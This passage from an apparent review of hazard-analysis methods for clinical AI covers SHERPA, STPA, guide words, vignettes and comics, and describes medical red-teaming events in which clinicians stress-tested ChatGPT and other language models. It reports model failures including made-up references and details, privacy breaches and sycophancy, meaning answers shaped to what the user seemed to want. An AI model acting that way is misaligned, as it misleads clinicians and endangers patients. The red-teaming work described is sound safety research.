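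The team identified 88 possible errors, including 28 in producing the labels and 28 in the final check of the medicines. The most common types were skipped checks (19 errors) and skipped actions (15). A pharmacist could still catch most of the earlier errors at the final check, but nearly all the errors in the check itself would reach the patient. SHERPA reveals this kind of weakness because the team has to look for a chance to recover from every error.

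Two earlier studies used FMEA in community pharmacies and found 30 and 39 failure modes. Ashour and colleagues found more errors with SHERPA and credit its fixed set of error types, but they could not tell whether the extra errors mattered as much. Some of the extra errors seem to arise because the set separates similar mistakes. For the patient's age, for example, the pharmacists listed both a missing check and an incomplete check, with the same consequence.

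Eleven of the 24 error types produced no entries, including both that concern timing. The group may have considered those errors and dismissed them, or passed over them quickly. Delay is one of the main dangers on a neonatal ward, so an empty row for timing would be a reason to ask the group again.

The set of errors could suggest that a pharmacist might leave out an action, but the pharmacists had to explain why. The main reason they gave was interruption, when a ringing telephone or a colleague's request makes the pharmacist lose their place. They were less inventive about remedies. Ashour and colleagues rated the 35 proposals on a scale that ranks a remedy higher the less it relies on people's behaviour. They rated 16 as weak, including training and reminder stickers, 14 as intermediate and 5 as strong. Nobody proposed a dispensing robot, perhaps because the pharmacists kept to changes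 they could make themselves.

Clinical experts had a narrower role in the study by Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Their system, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. It learned from past records by reinforcement learning, in which a program gets rewards for good outcomes, in this case the patient's survival. Using expert opinion and the medical literature, the team defined four hazardous decisions:

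- giving little or no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure;
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure;
- giving no fluids to a patient who has low blood pressure and probably too little fluid;
- giving the maximum dose of fluids to a patient who already has plenty.

Because these definitions were precise, the team could count how often each decision occurred. Clinicians had made one of the four decisions at 21,489 of the 984,269 points in the records. The AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. The team then retrained it with a penalty for these decisions, which reduced the figure to 18,929, 12% lower than the clinicians' figure. A hazard list can therefore help to improve a system as well as warn about it, if the hazards are specific enough to measure.

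When blood pressure was low, clinicians chose the "hazardous" option of little or no treatment 54% of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that some of them may have deliberately tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the definition of a hazard includes some sensible decisions. All four hazards also concern doses of the two drugs, because the team chose hazards that match what the system can recommend. The counts would therefore not include a physician who examines patients less often because the system seems to be managing the doses.

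### Analyses by the people who build the systems

Engineers often carry out these analyses themselves. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to AI systems that help clinicians diagnose disease from medical images, but does not report that any clinician took part. It covers only the exchange between clinician and system, leaving out poor data, faults in the algorithm and problems with the imaging equipment.

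Their five hazards are overreliance on the system, unjustified distrust of it, unclear or inconsistent explanations, communication breakdown, and a mismatch between the system's output and the clinician's understanding of it. From these they derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them. The hazards are plausible but would fit almost any diagnostic tool. Someone who worked in a skin clinic could probably have said when they would occur, for example at the end of a long list of patients.

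Hagiwara and colleagues did check whether one of the hazards was realistic. On 40 images of skin lesions, they used two methods to highlight the parts that influenced the AI's diagnosis. On average, both methods highlighted only 13% of the area that at least one of them highlighted. Clinicians could therefore get quite different impressions of the AI's reasoning, depending on which method was used.

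They accept that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, but argue that their scenarios cover the full range of relevant failures between clinician and AI. This seems too strong, because although STPA can make an analyst consider every arrow in a diagram, whoever draws the diagram may leave out arrows that matter.

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) applied HAZOP-style guide words to responsibilities instead of physical processes. They were developing a tool that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes will develop a complication or have an event such as a heart attack within six months. They drew a diagram of who is responsible for what, from the clinic staff who entered the training data to the clinician who sees the patient. They then applied guide words such as "missing", "misassigned", "overloaded" and "conflict" to each responsibility.

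The analysis showed that somebody needed to take on checking the quality of the software tools behind the predictor. It also revealed a problem with the team's own remedies. In four of the seven rows of analysis that Ryan and colleagues published, the remedy for a wrong, conflicting or unhelpful output includes relying on the clinician's expertise. Each remedy looks reasonable alone, but together they lengthen the consultation and make the clinician responsible for weaknesses that other people introduced. Ryan and colleagues worry that the clinician could become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for a system they did not build. The word "overloaded" prompts a team to look at everything one person has to do, which helps it notice a build-up that is easy to miss when considering one failure at a time.

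Ryan and colleagues also tried the method outside medicine, on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and each time it lost track of the pedestrian's path. In the diagram, the collision warning is "late" and Uber's risk analysis is "insufficient", and the links between them show how the company's decisions left more of the risk with the safety driver. But they worked from accident reports and already knew the outcome, so the case shows that guide words can describe an accident clearly, not whether test drivers would have used them to predict it.

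### Time, training and a facilitator

The pharmacists' three focus groups lasted between 57 and 85 minutes each. Even if all three had lasted 85 minutes, they would have had less than three minutes for each of the 88 errors, including its consequence, ratings and remedies. These times exclude the training, the 12 hours of observation and a separate session to correct the task analysis. A pharmacist and a human factors specialist ran the groups, and few wards could easily find such a pair. Ashour and colleagues describe the process as laborious.

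SWIFT is cheaper, and at the anticoagulation clinic it took only a third of the time that HFMEA did.

STPA probably requires the most preparation, because few hospital staff have drawn a control diagram. For a second case study, of an insulin pump that sets its own doses, Rismani and colleagues' lead analyst met regularly with two AI researchers for eight months. The team's guideline provides templates and a worked example to make the method easier. They tried the guideline with graduate students and in workshops, so it is unclear how well a nurse with only an afternoon to spare could use it.

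### Hazards that match no prompt

A more basic objection is that people who work through a fixed set of prompts may overlook what the prompts don't cover. The study of the dressing robot offers some evidence. The robot helps a person put on a jacket or surgical gown, so it has to touch them, which most robot safety standards treat as something to avoid.

One researcher did both analyses. For errors by the robot, the researcher applied SHARD's five guide words to each of 20 points in a flowchart and recorded 105 hazards, such as a snagged garment, a misread sensor or a long delay before the robot replies. This seemed to treat the human side superficially, so the researcher used STPA for errors by the user and recorded another 41 hazards, such as a user losing their balance, moving suddenly or changing their mind halfway through. The totals do not show which method is better, because the two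 methods were applied to different kinds of error. Five guide words at 20 points also make 100 questions, so the count of 105 probably depends largely on the size of the flowchart.

A second researcher then looked for what both analyses had missed. The analyses covered how relatives and pets might distract or injure the user, but not how the robot could harm those relatives and pets. They also largely left out effects that build up over months. For example, a user might grow tired of a robot that keeps making small mistakes, or come to depend on it because it helps too often. When a person slowly stops dressing themselves, no single step goes wrong, so the words "early", "late" and "omission" are unlikely to bring the problem to mind.

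Delgado Bellamy and colleagues suggest adding the guide word "periodically", so that analysts consider what happens when an action repeats many times. They also suggest asking healthcare experts to judge the long-term effects. These changes would probably help with dependence, but they could propose the word only because somebody had already noticed the gap without its help.

STPA has a similar limit. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that its diagram of control and feedback captures shared decisions and social influence poorly. A junior nurse may see that a baby is getting worse and say nothing because the senior physician has just declared the baby well. The diagram can show the missing feedback but has no natural way to show that she was afraid to speak.

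People without prompts can miss a great deal too. Few people on a ward that worries about late treatment would think to ask what happens if a blood culture comes too early, but a guide word prompts the question. At the anticoagulation clinic, however, the problems with other services came out in the open interviews, not the workshops. Prompts seem to help people search a diagram more thoroughly, while open conversation is better at revealing what the diagram leaves out. But none of these studies gave a similar group the same diagram without the prompts, so we can't tell how many of the 88 dispensing errors the pharmacists would have named anyway.

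Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts, preferably from different backgrounds, carry out the analysis and compare their lists. A neonatal nurse doing the analysis would probably have noticed that the diagram of the ward didn't include a nurse.

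## Do scenario vignettes widen the search or distort it?

A scenario vignette can centre on a nurse who sees a baby getting worse and is afraid to contradict a senior physician, whereas a control diagram has no natural place for her. The writer chooses a person, a setting and a chain of events, so the reader can follow an error, or a correct output that somebody misreads, through to its consequences. But the writer also decides how everyone behaves and how the story ends, so a vignette can make one route to harm very clear while giving the reader little reason to look for others.

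### One night with the sepsis alarm

For the neonatal ward, a vignette might read:

> Noor was born at 28 weeks and is now 12 days old. At midnight on a Sunday, her nurse, Esther, notices that she looks pale and hardly stirs when Esther changes her. Esther phones Dr Visser, the only physician on duty for two wards. He checks the screen, sees a low score and no alarm, and promises to come when he can. Then the alarm sounds for a baby on the other ward, so he goes there first and finds that baby well. Esther thinks about phoning again, but Dr Visser sounded tired and the score is still low. When he reaches Noor at 3:40 a.m., her blood pressure is falling.

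Rismani and colleagues had already identified the central danger, which is falsely reassuring silence. The vignette adds circumstances that reveal two more hazards. A false alarm for one baby delays the examination of another because it changes the order in which Dr Visser sees them. The low score also makes Esther less willing to insist. A workflow diagram usually follows one baby at a time, so it would probably not show a delay that starts on a different ward.

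The vignette leaves out a lot. No healthy baby gets antibiotics because of a false alarm, no sensor slips, and no software update changes how the alarm behaves. Noor's parents are at home. The vignette shows no gradual change, so nothing prompts a reader to ask whether nurses will check the babies' colour less often after a year with the alarm. The reader also can't tell whether a night like this would happen every month or once in ten years.

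The ending also makes Dr Visser's decision look careless, because readers soon realise that Noor is ill. But he has to choose between a pale baby with a low score and a baby whose alarm is sounding, and on many other nights his choice would have been right.

### Stories written by practitioners

Experts can write vignettes as well as read them. CASMI's *AI Safety* describes a workshop run by a research centre at Northwestern University, where people from medicine, law and journalism wrote stories about AI in their own fields, in groups that also included technologists. Each story needed a time and place, characters with goals, and events that led logically to some effect on the field.

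In one of the medical stories, a man called Bill waits for hours at a crowded clinic to have a dark spot on his skin examined. A model classes the spot as a harmless mole, and the exhausted doctor agrees at once. Months later, a dermatologist recognises it as skin cancer. The developers had trained the model only on images from a different kind of machine, and it classed every image from this clinic as benign. A model card could give the type of machine in a few words, but a reader would have to imagine the crowded waiting room and the tired doctor.

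The same story shows how easily a reader can overlook a doubtful step in a scenario. If the model called every spot benign, someone at a busy clinic might well notice that it had never found a cancer, but a reader who follows only Bill has no reason to think of the other patients.

In another story, the harm can happen without any model error. An older woman with a bad cough asks a public chatbot about it, and the chatbot suggests, perhaps correctly, that she has a serious condition. Her doctor is wary of patients who arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis, so he tells her to rest and check back in two weeks, and she gets worse. In a third story, a learning platform steers sporty male medical students towards orthopaedic surgery for years, until fewer men go into psychiatry. No single step fails, so the guide words that missed the slow effects of the dressing robot would probably miss this problem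 too.

CASMI reports that participants found issues that outsiders might have missed, but it calls the exercise a proof of concept and did not aim for complete coverage. Earlier in the workshop, participants had listed harms without writing stories. The list for law includes general items such as the erosion of trust, and it has separate entries for leaks of private information and breaches of confidentiality. The stories are more specific, but nobody measured whether they revealed hazards missing from the lists.

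### Different harms, but hardly more of them

The storytelling study by Zhao and colleagues divided 45 people into three groups of 15 and asked them to fill in the part of a model card that covers good and bad uses. One group had no story. Another read two short stories about the same AI system, one with a good outcome and one with a bad one. The third discussed such stories with simulated experts. The systems were an app that infers emotional state from video of a person's face, a device that listens to older people with dementia, and an app that estimates carbohydrates from photographs of meals.

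The table shows how many harms each group named, how many of these fell into the three most common types (worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy), and their entropy, which measures how evenly they were spread across all 17 types.

| Group | Harms named | In the three most common types | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 62 | 49 (79%) | 2.33 |
| Story | 69 | 42 (61%) | 2.93 |
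| Story and discussion | 68 | 29 (43%) | 3.70 |

The stories changed which harms people named much more than how many. People who had read and discussed stories mentioned unusual harms largely in place of common ones. That could matter on a ward where the main danger is a common one, such as late treatment, and only three nurses can attend the session.

We cannot attribute the largest rise to the stories alone, because the third group also spent about 15 minutes with a simulated moderator and two simulated experts, in software that offered prompts such as "What could go wrong?" A conversation with real colleagues might have had the same effect without any story. Even the group that only read stories saw five extra introductory slides explaining how stories can help people think about harms and benefits.

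The participants were mostly technical. Only three had a background in nursing or medicine, and two of those were in the discussion group. Of the 199 harms the three groups named, just one concerned extra work. Ward staff would probably have raised extra work far more often, since clinical tools tend to move work from one group of staff to another. The systems were also all designed for consumers rather than for clinicians making decisions in a hospital.

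The coders' agreement was modest, the study had no check on realism, and some of the variety may not have concerned the systems in the study. Zhao and colleagues quote harms from people who had read stories, including one about a biased recruiting tool and another about deepfake videos. If the coders counted these, the variety score rose without adding anything about a health app.

Participants' comments suggest that a story can at least help people start thinking of risks. One participant could not think of any until "the story shifted my focus to the negative aspect of things".

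### Stories for developers who see no problem

Some people don't look for hazards because they assume there are none. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed teams at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) practices. One data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none. The researchers suspected that news coverage had led developers to think of AI harm as a matter of race and gender, and that those whose projects involved neither therefore felt the subject didn't concern them.

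To reach such people, Nahar and colleagues designed "sticky stories", named after a book about why people remember some ideas and forget others. Each story should be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant to the developer's own system, and a set of them should be diverse. In their opening example, an AI system schedules lift repairs according to how much people use each lift. David is the only employee who needs the accessible lift, so the system keeps postponing its repairs until the lift breaks down and traps him for hours. A developer who had dismissed reports of biased hiring tools might still recognise the problem in a story about routine maintenance.

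A language model wrote the sticky stories in several steps, and the researchers compared 120 of them with 120 plain stories that the same model wrote from a single prompt. They also used the model to rate the stories and checked its ratings against human ones. It rated 99% of the sticky stories severe and 78% surprising, compared with 68% and 35% of the plain ones. The sticky stories did slightly worse on relevance (89% against 98%), partly because some were too dramatic for readers to relate to.

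The five qualities do not include likelihood. The stories were rewritten to be less typical, and the last step was to pick the two with the greatest harm. These choices make sense for catching a bored developer's attention, but they favour rare events.

The researchers then tested the stories with 29 people who worked on machine learning. Each looked for harms in one of their own projects, first without stories and then with either plain or sticky ones. The table gives averages per person.

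| Stories in the second task | Time, first task | Time, second task | Harms, first task | Harms, second task | New categories of harm in the second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5 min | 8.3 min | 1.46 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4 min | 16.6 min | 1.31 | 2.31 | 1.38 |

People who read sticky stories spent about twice as long on the second task as people who read plain ones, and they thought of more new kinds of harm. The two kinds of story can be compared fairly because both came second. Comparing either with no story is harder, since the task without stories always came first and people may have improved with practice or grown tired. The gain was modest, at about one extra harm per person, and nobody checked whether the extra harms were realistic.

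Even a far-fetched story could help a participant identify a realistic hazard. One participant, who worked on code generation, had named no harms in the first task. He called a story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", but while arguing against it he conceded that a model could become too closely fitted to English and work poorly for people who write code in other languages.

The researchers saw no substantial difference between the conditions in how the five participants who already cared about responsible AI identified harms. Clinicians who volunteer for a hazard workshop are probably more like these five than like the indifferent developers, because they have seen patients harmed. Sticky stories might therefore be more useful to the company that sells the sepsis alarm than to the nurses who respond to it.

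### Comics about a housing algorithm

Two studies used comics to ask workers in homeless services, who know their field from experience, about an AI system they dealt with. The system ranks people for scarce housing in a US county. It uses county records to predict whether a person who stays homeless will, within 12 months, visit an emergency room more than four times, enter a mental health hospital or go to jail. It then gives the person a score from 1 to 10, and a higher score can lead to more support.

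In the earlier study, *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) drew eight comic boards, one for each part of the system's design, from its purpose to its data and its use. The first panels of each board introduced a design decision through a character who needed housing. The next panel was blank, and the researchers asked participants what they would do. After answering, participants saw a final panel showing what the county had actually done.

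Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people one at a time: 4 county workers who used the system, 5 people from charities and other services, and 12 who were or had been homeless. The researchers chose comics partly because some participants found reading difficult. The character had no stated gender, and participants could talk about the character's situation instead of their own. The table shows some of the problems participants raised.

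| What the system relies on | What participants pointed out |
|---|---|
| Emergency room visits show who is in danger | A person who stops going may have moved into a tent and become sicker, while another may go only to escape the cold |
| County records show who needs help | Free clinics may keep no records, young people may have none, and victims of domestic violence may give false details out of fear |
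| Past records still apply | A person's situation can change over a weekend, and a new outreach programme had changed which people the county reached |
| Staff can correct a wrong score | Workers felt discouraged from using the alternative assessment |
| A high score leads to suitable housing | Some people with a score of 10 went into programmes with too little support, because those had more places |

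These are specific, plausible failures, and several depend on knowledge that developers could not get from the data. One county worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3. Participants also questioned the purpose of the system. Hospital stays and jail bookings cost the county money, so a service provider suspected that the score measured expense to institutions more than harm to people.

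The comics alone don't explain the concerns workers raised. The county had been using the system for more than two years, so workers could remember failures instead of having to foresee them. Workers also learned new facts from the boards, because the county had kept the workings of the score from its own staff. A plain summary of the same facts might have prompted many of the same concerns, but no group received one. Kuo and colleagues analysed the answers across all eight boards together, so we don't know which panels led to which concerns.

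A year later, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) turned the problems themselves into comics in *AI Failure Cards*. Two service providers who worked with the researchers used their personal networks to collect 45 cases in which the housing system had harmed somebody. The team sorted these into seven recurring failures and drew a four-panel comic for each, with invented characters to protect people's privacy. They showed the cards to 22 people, of whom 11 had been homeless, 8 worked in homeless services and 3 were policy advocates.

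One character, Charlie, avoids mental health services because an institution has treated him badly before, and his lack of hospital records lowers his score. A worker said "there are lots of Charlie[s]". A man who had been homeless recognised his own case in a card about missing data, because he had come from another county and had no local records. Others added that poor people may avoid the emergency room because of its cost.

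The cards described the failures to participants, so the study mainly shows that participants understood them and could suggest remedies, such as adding the records of medical teams who treat people on the street. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other failures neither they nor the participants knew about. But participants also raised points that the cards didn't cover. One worker warned that a person with a severe drug addiction may be in more danger alone in a flat than on the street, where others can notice an overdose. Another described telling rejected applicants that too many people were waiting, which is kinder than a bare refusal but could leave them unaware that a score had affected the decision.

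When workers recognise Charlie, they also provide a check on realism that the storytelling and sticky story studies lack. The check is rough because people who have met several Charlies may overestimate how common they are. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CommunityAI*, the project has since grown into a set of open methods that other organisations can adapt. A hospital adapting them would need its own cases, and it would have none for an alarm that nobody has used yet.

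### Why a detailed story seems likely

Every detail in a story is one more thing that has to happen. If *A* and *B* are two events, the chance that both occur is:

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*)

The probability that A and B are both true can never be greater than the probability of A alone. Yet a detailed story often seems more probable than a bare statement, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in experiments published in 1983. In the best known, students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They then chose which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

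Experts also commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Tversky and Kahneman gave physicians the case of a woman with a blood clot in her lung and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. Most thought she was more likely to have both breathlessness and weakness on one side of the body than to have the weakness at all. Breathlessness is typical of a clot in the lung, so including it made the combination seem to fit, even though the weakness is not typical. Across five such cases, physicians made the error about nine times in ten.

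People who read a vignette usually see it without a simpler statement beside it. Another of the experiments, from 1982, matches that situation. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the coming year. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations. Both groups gave low estimates, but the second group's average was more than three times as high. The invasion gave forecasters a reason why the break might happen, much as Dr Visser's trip to the other ward gives readers a reason for the delay.

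Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Each group tended to think the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that the effect depends on how easy the event is to picture. They told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining the disease made students think they were less likely to catch it.

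If the same holds for hazards, vignettes will exaggerate those that are easy to picture, such as a pale baby and an unanswered phone call, and play down those that are hard to picture, such as a model that slowly becomes less accurate after the ward changes its monitors. A clumsy story about a hazard of the second kind might even make staff worry less about it.

### Finding a hazard and judging how often it happens

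These effects do little damage while experts are only looking for hazards. If a vignette leads a nurse to name something far-fetched, the team can discuss it for a few minutes and cross it off. The main drawback is that a group that spends its afternoon on Noor has less time to consider slipped sensors.

The damage is greater when the same people then estimate how often a hazard will occur. In the earlier example of failure mode and effects analysis, a missed blood culture had a risk priority number of 180. If a vivid story raised its occurrence score from 4 to 6, the number would rise to 270, and the failure might rank above others that happen more often. If the story ended terribly, the severity score could rise too.

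A story can also lead people to underrate a hazard, because they judge how likely its particular plot is and forget the wider danger. On the published figures, about 53 of every 100 infected babies would set off no early alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that the physician delays examining one in five of those, or about 11 babies, because the alarm is silent. If a false alarm elsewhere adds to the delay in a quarter of these cases, fewer than three match Noor's story. A team that dismissed her story as too unlikely to matter could overlook the other eight or so delayed examinations.

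Teams can reduce both errors by removing the names and the plot before they give any scores. They would then rate "an infected baby waits because no alarm has sounded" and ask what else could lead to it. The wording of the question also matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About two-thirds gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many out of 100 men, only about a quarter did. A ward could likewise ask people who have not read the vignette how many of 100 infected babies would wait.

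The comic boards suggest that a vignette could bring out more hazards if the writer left the ending blank. If the story stopped when Dr Visser put down the phone, the nurses would have to say what happens next. One might answer that on her ward Esther would ring the consultant at home, a safeguard the writer hadn't known about. Another might ask what Esther would do if the consultant looked at the same low score.

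## What does trying the system reveal?

Nurses who finish Noor's story themselves still have to guess what the alarm would do. With a working version of the system, they could enter a case and find out. The output might surprise even the developers, whereas a vignette contains only the failures its writer thought of.

But a failure appears only if somebody enters a case that triggers it. The five common ways to let experts try a system differ mainly in who chooses the cases.

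| Way of trying the system | Who chooses the inputs | What could happen with the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted demo: a developer or seller shows prepared examples | The presenter | Staff watch the alarm sound hours before doctors had suspected an infection |
| Free hands-on use: experts try whatever they like | The expert | A nurse runs the records of babies whose illness had puzzled her |
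| Interactive model card: a card with a working model built in | The expert, often starting from the developer's suggestions | A physician reads that the model is for babies born by 32 weeks, then tries one born at 35 |
| Structured red teaming: experts deliberately look for harmful or wrong output | The expert, within the organisers' instructions | Physicians and engineers search together for infected babies with low scores |
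| Review of sampled output: experts check what the system does with ordinary cases | Whoever draws the sample | Two physicians check the scores from 30 randomly chosen nights |

The sepsis alarm is awkward to try because it needs hours of monitor readings, which nobody can type in, so staff would have to use old records. Chatbots and image models are much easier to try, since anyone can ask a question or upload a photograph.

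### Trying your own examples

Many people first see a model run on examples someone else chose. For *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 designers, user researchers and product managers, some of whom had first seen a model in a demo by a data scientist or a seller. To get around this, two put together their own inputs and asked the engineers to run them. A ward could do the same by giving the sepsis alarm's developers a list of babies whose infections had been hard to spot.

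Some demos contain no AI. *fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) reports interviews with ten people in similar jobs, one of whom would build a realistic prototype and then secretly play the part of the model. This tests a screen layout without the expense of building a model, but the person playing the model can make only the mistakes they can imagine.

Moore and colleagues also asked the ten participants to try to break a real model that names the objects in a photograph. They had to imagine using it in an app for learning foreign words. One participant pictured a tourist in a French café and uploaded a photo of a croissant, which the model labelled a cat. Another thought of a physics student and found that the model mistook planets for balls. A third had heard that image models have trouble with people of colour, and the model did fail to detect a dark-skinned person. That led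 him to try a photo of someone with many facial tattoos, whom the model also missed.

Experts can test a hunch on a working model, which they can't do with a printed card. Each failure can give them an idea for the next case to try, and they can draw on what they know about the people who will use the system.

A failure can be hard to interpret, though. *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models* (2025) describes a research team that built prototypes to find out what pre-trained models could do. When a prototype failed, the team could not easily tell whether they had worded the request badly or asked too much of the model. A nurse who gets a poor answer might blame her own wording and not mention it. But if her colleagues would word the question the same way, the poor answer is a hazard whatever its cause.

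### A document and a model together

In the main part of their study, Liao and colleagues gave participants both documentation and examples of a model's output. The model summarised articles by picking out three sentences. Participants were asked to design a feature to help people on a social platform understand the articles they share. To save time, the researchers chose 20 articles and ran the model on them, so participants judged real output but did not choose the inputs.

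Examples and documentation helped in different ways. The examples let designers picture how a user would react to a summary. A list of possible harms, which the researchers introduced later, led seven participants to think of harms specific to their own designs. One wondered whether the model would summarise simple articles well and complicated ones badly, which might favour clickbait. That pattern would be hard to notice by reading one summary at a time.

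Six of the 23 participants had little experience of designing with AI. Five of these six did not look through several examples, compared with 2 of the other 17. Yet three of them felt they understood the model well, compared with 2 of the 17. The numbers are small, but an organiser probably shouldn't take an expert's confidence after a demo as a sign that they have seen enough.

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) built a card for a model that classified sentences as positive or negative. Readers could type in their own sentences, disagree with the result, upload data and see how accurate the model was for different groups of people. The researchers tested the card with 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in machine learning.

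After seeing the model's ordinary card, almost half of the analysts could not correctly say what the model did. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to understand, and 15 said that adding their own examples helped. But everyone saw the ordinary card first, and the interactive card also had plainer language and a better layout. The ordinary card also had a box for trying out a sentence. Clearer writing may therefore have helped as much as hands-on use.

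Trying the model did little to make analysts think about safety. The card offered ready-made sentences that mentioned sensitive characteristics such as race, but most analysts preferred to write their own, and only four said these features could prompt discussion of ethics. One asked how she was supposed to know which uses were unintended. People who test only what occurs to them may miss the same hazards as people who list hazards from memory.

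Moore and colleagues tried to give this kind of testing more structure. Before running the model in their tool, a designer describes a user and a situation, chooses an image, and marks what the model should find in it. The tool then lists the differences between those marks and the model's output. Ten new participants, eight designers and two product managers, used both this tool and an ordinary interactive model card, in random order. All ten wrote down types of failure or possible remedies when using the tool. None did with the card, although five talked about patterns they had noticed. Part of the difference is probably because only the tool had space for such notes.

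Two-thirds of the objects that participants marked belonged to categories the model had not been trained to identify. A model card could have listed the categories it was trained on, but few readers would notice that croissants were missing from a long list unless they were already thinking about a café.

These three studies recruited designers, managers and analysts, and did not require them to know the workplace where the model would be used. Clinicians have taken part mainly in red teaming and output reviews.

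### Eighty people and four versions of ChatGPT

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event at Stanford with 80 participants, including clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. Each table had at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. Participants wrote difficult requests that a clinician might realistically make, such as summarising a patient's notes or suggesting a treatment, and recorded what was wrong with the answers.

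The researchers ran 376 prompts through four models that are now old. They used the versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access that were available in late 2023, and added GPT-4o in September 2024. Medical students reviewed all 1,504 responses, with two reviewers for each and a third to settle disagreements. They judged 303 (20.1%) inappropriate. About half of these contained false or misleading information, a third were biased, almost a quarter could have harmed a patient who followed them, and a tenth breached privacy.

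The individual findings are more useful for anticipating hazards than the total. For example:

- One set of notes recorded a caesarean section, but the model stated that the patient had never been pregnant.
- A model gave real scientific references that had nothing to do with its advice.
- When a physician asked a model to complete a note about a woman who had just arrived from China, it made up a job for her as a computer programmer.
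- A model knew that a patient's diagnosis should not be left in a public place, but still drafted a letter with a diagnosis for the lobby of the patient's office.

The last of these matters to anyone planning a demo, because a hospital manager who only asked the model about privacy would have got a reassuring answer. They would have had to give it a task to see the problem. Chang and colleagues observed that clinicians contributed ethically difficult situations, while technical participants knew how to test a model's limits. A team with only one of these groups would probably have found less.

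A hospital can't use the 20.1% figure to estimate how often the models would have failed in ordinary use, because participants were looking for failures. The figure would also be a poor guide to a current model, because the rate varied between versions and did not always fall with newer ones. GPT-3.5 gave the most inappropriate responses (25.8%) and GPT-4 the fewest (16.5%), while the rate for GPT-4o, the newest version, was 20.5%.

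Some answers also got worse. GPT-3.5 responded appropriately to 279 of the prompts, but at least one later version did not for 81 of these (29%). At least one later version responded appropriately to 85 of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. A clinician who had tried GPT-3.5 and noted which tasks it handled well would therefore have had an unreliable list a year later. Chance may explain some of these changes, since a model can answer the same question differently each time and the researchers collected only one response per prompt from each version. This variability is another reason not to rely on a single successful trial.

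### Starting from a clinician's working day

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with a similar design, held at the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference in Toronto in August 2024. The 46 participants formed 12 groups of three to five, each with at least one clinical expert. Eighteen participants had a clinical background, in fields such as cancer care, emergency medicine and paediatrics. The groups had about two hours and a choice of four models, all since superseded.

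*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Machine Learning for Healthcare, 2024) instructed each group of participants to begin by asking a clinician to describe their work. The group then thought of tasks a model might help with and tried them. Participants had to act like clinicians trying to help a patient, whereas organisers of red teaming often ask them to act like someone with bad intentions. A realistic clinical request counted as a vulnerability if it led to a potentially harmful response, such as one that overstated or understated a risk, sounded too certain or left out something important.

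The groups reported 32 such requests, which the organisers sorted by type of failure. Some requests count under more than one type.

| Type of failure | Requests | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 6 | Made up a detail or a reference |
| Misread image | 6 | Misinterpreted an image, such as an X-ray |
| Anchoring | 5 | Fixed on a misleading detail in the request |
| Incorrect medical knowledge | 5 | Stated something false about medicine |
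| Sycophancy | 4 | Gave the answer that the user seemed to want |
| Omission | 3 | Ignored or left out relevant medical information |
| Vagueness | 2 | Gave an answer too general to use |
| Bias from non-medical training data | 2 | Applied an everyday meaning or idea that did not fit |
| Lack of expert knowledge | 1 | Got a rare or complex case wrong |
| Wrong priorities | 1 | Put possible diagnoses in the wrong order |

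In one case, a user asked about surgery for a 79-year-old woman with knee pain, and the model favoured a knee replacement. The reviewer thought her symptoms pointed to other conditions, such as sciatica, which a new knee would not help. In another, the user asked which of two patients should get a liver transplant first, but gave a severity score for only one of them. The model justified its choice by assuming that the other patient's score was lower. A computer scientist might have found either answer convincing.

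All ten types are faults in the model's response, so they leave out problems such as a correct summary that arrives after the ward round, or a nurse who takes on checking summaries without extra time. The groups began with a clinician's work, but the form they filled in was for recording harmful responses and had no obvious place for problems elsewhere in the work. A red team that also had a workflow diagram and a few guide words might have recorded some of these problems.

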